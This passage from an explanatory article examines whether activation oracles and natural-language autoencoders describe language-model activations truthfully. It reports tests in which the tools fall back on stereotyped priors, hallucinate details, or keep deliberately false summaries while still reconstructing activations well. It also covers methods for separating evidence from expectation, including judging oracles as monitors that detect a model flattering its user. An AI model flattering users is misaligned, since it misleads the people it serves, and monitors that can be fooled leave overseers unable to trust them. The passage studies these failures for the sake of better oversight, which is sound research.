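In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught the target model the country, favourite food and other details of invented people. The oracle had learned none of these details. When they fitted the stereotypes that go with the names, the oracle gave the right country 72% of the time. That fell to 3% when Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people. Its answers then matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up names and details, the oracle was never right.

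In a reversed test, the oracle had knowledge that the target lacked. An oracle that reported only what the target had learned would never have given the invented answers, but this one gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

Guessing explains part of the scores in the reversed test, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Another possible cause of the failures on invented people is that the target's activations didn't contain the details in a readable form. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right. The result with shuffled details is the strongest, because the oracle's mistakes followed its own priors.

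*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar problems with publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for details, the oracles confidently gave false answers.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove the shortcut through training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but their best oracles still hallucinate frequently.

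In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and the description only has to let a second model rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude to make the descriptions readable (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The finished descriptions tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

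The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes what happens when the initial summaries are deliberately false. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge model compared the descriptions with the text.

| Initial summaries | Variance in activations explained | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

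Reconstruction was almost equally good in both cases, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. Larger systems do better. The post cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were plausible but only 24% of claims about details were.

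### Telling evidence from expectation

An oracle's answer depends on both the activation and what the oracle would have answered anyway. For a question q, an activation h and an answer a, one can separate the two by comparing probabilities:

evidence = log p(a | h, q) − log p(a | q).

The second probability is an average over activations from many other inputs. If an answer has a probability of 0.60 with this activation and 0.55 on average, the evidence for it is only 0.09, despite its high probability. If another answer has a probability of 0.30 with this activation and 0.01 on average, the evidence is 3.4.

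Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answered "no" to almost everything. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But its bias toward "no" was weaker when the model was flattering the user, and ranking the cases by the strength of that bias gave an AUC of 0.83. The activations had therefore affected the oracle, but its default answer hid the effect.

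Repeated sampling is a less direct check. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the 19.4% of cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right. But all ten samples come from the same oracle, so they can agree because of a shared expectation, as the 20 Shapley explainers could.

Comparing activations from different inputs doesn't rule out text inversion, since different inputs usually have different text. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark therefore includes activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ. Another control is to train a copy of the oracle on the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found similar performance, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the two versions did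 perform equally well, oracles would be less useful for monitoring, though they could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information.

An answer that changes with the input can still be false. In the Qwen experiment, every initial summary included the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Further training removed it within 100 steps because it took up space without helping to reconstruct anything. The false summaries remained because they differed from one text to the next in ways the second model could use. They would also pass a test that only checks whether the answer changes.

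Checking whether a description is right about the model requires intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description's rabbit references to mouse references, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. It still supports the claim about rhyming on this one prompt, which neither a good reconstruction nor a high average score could have done.
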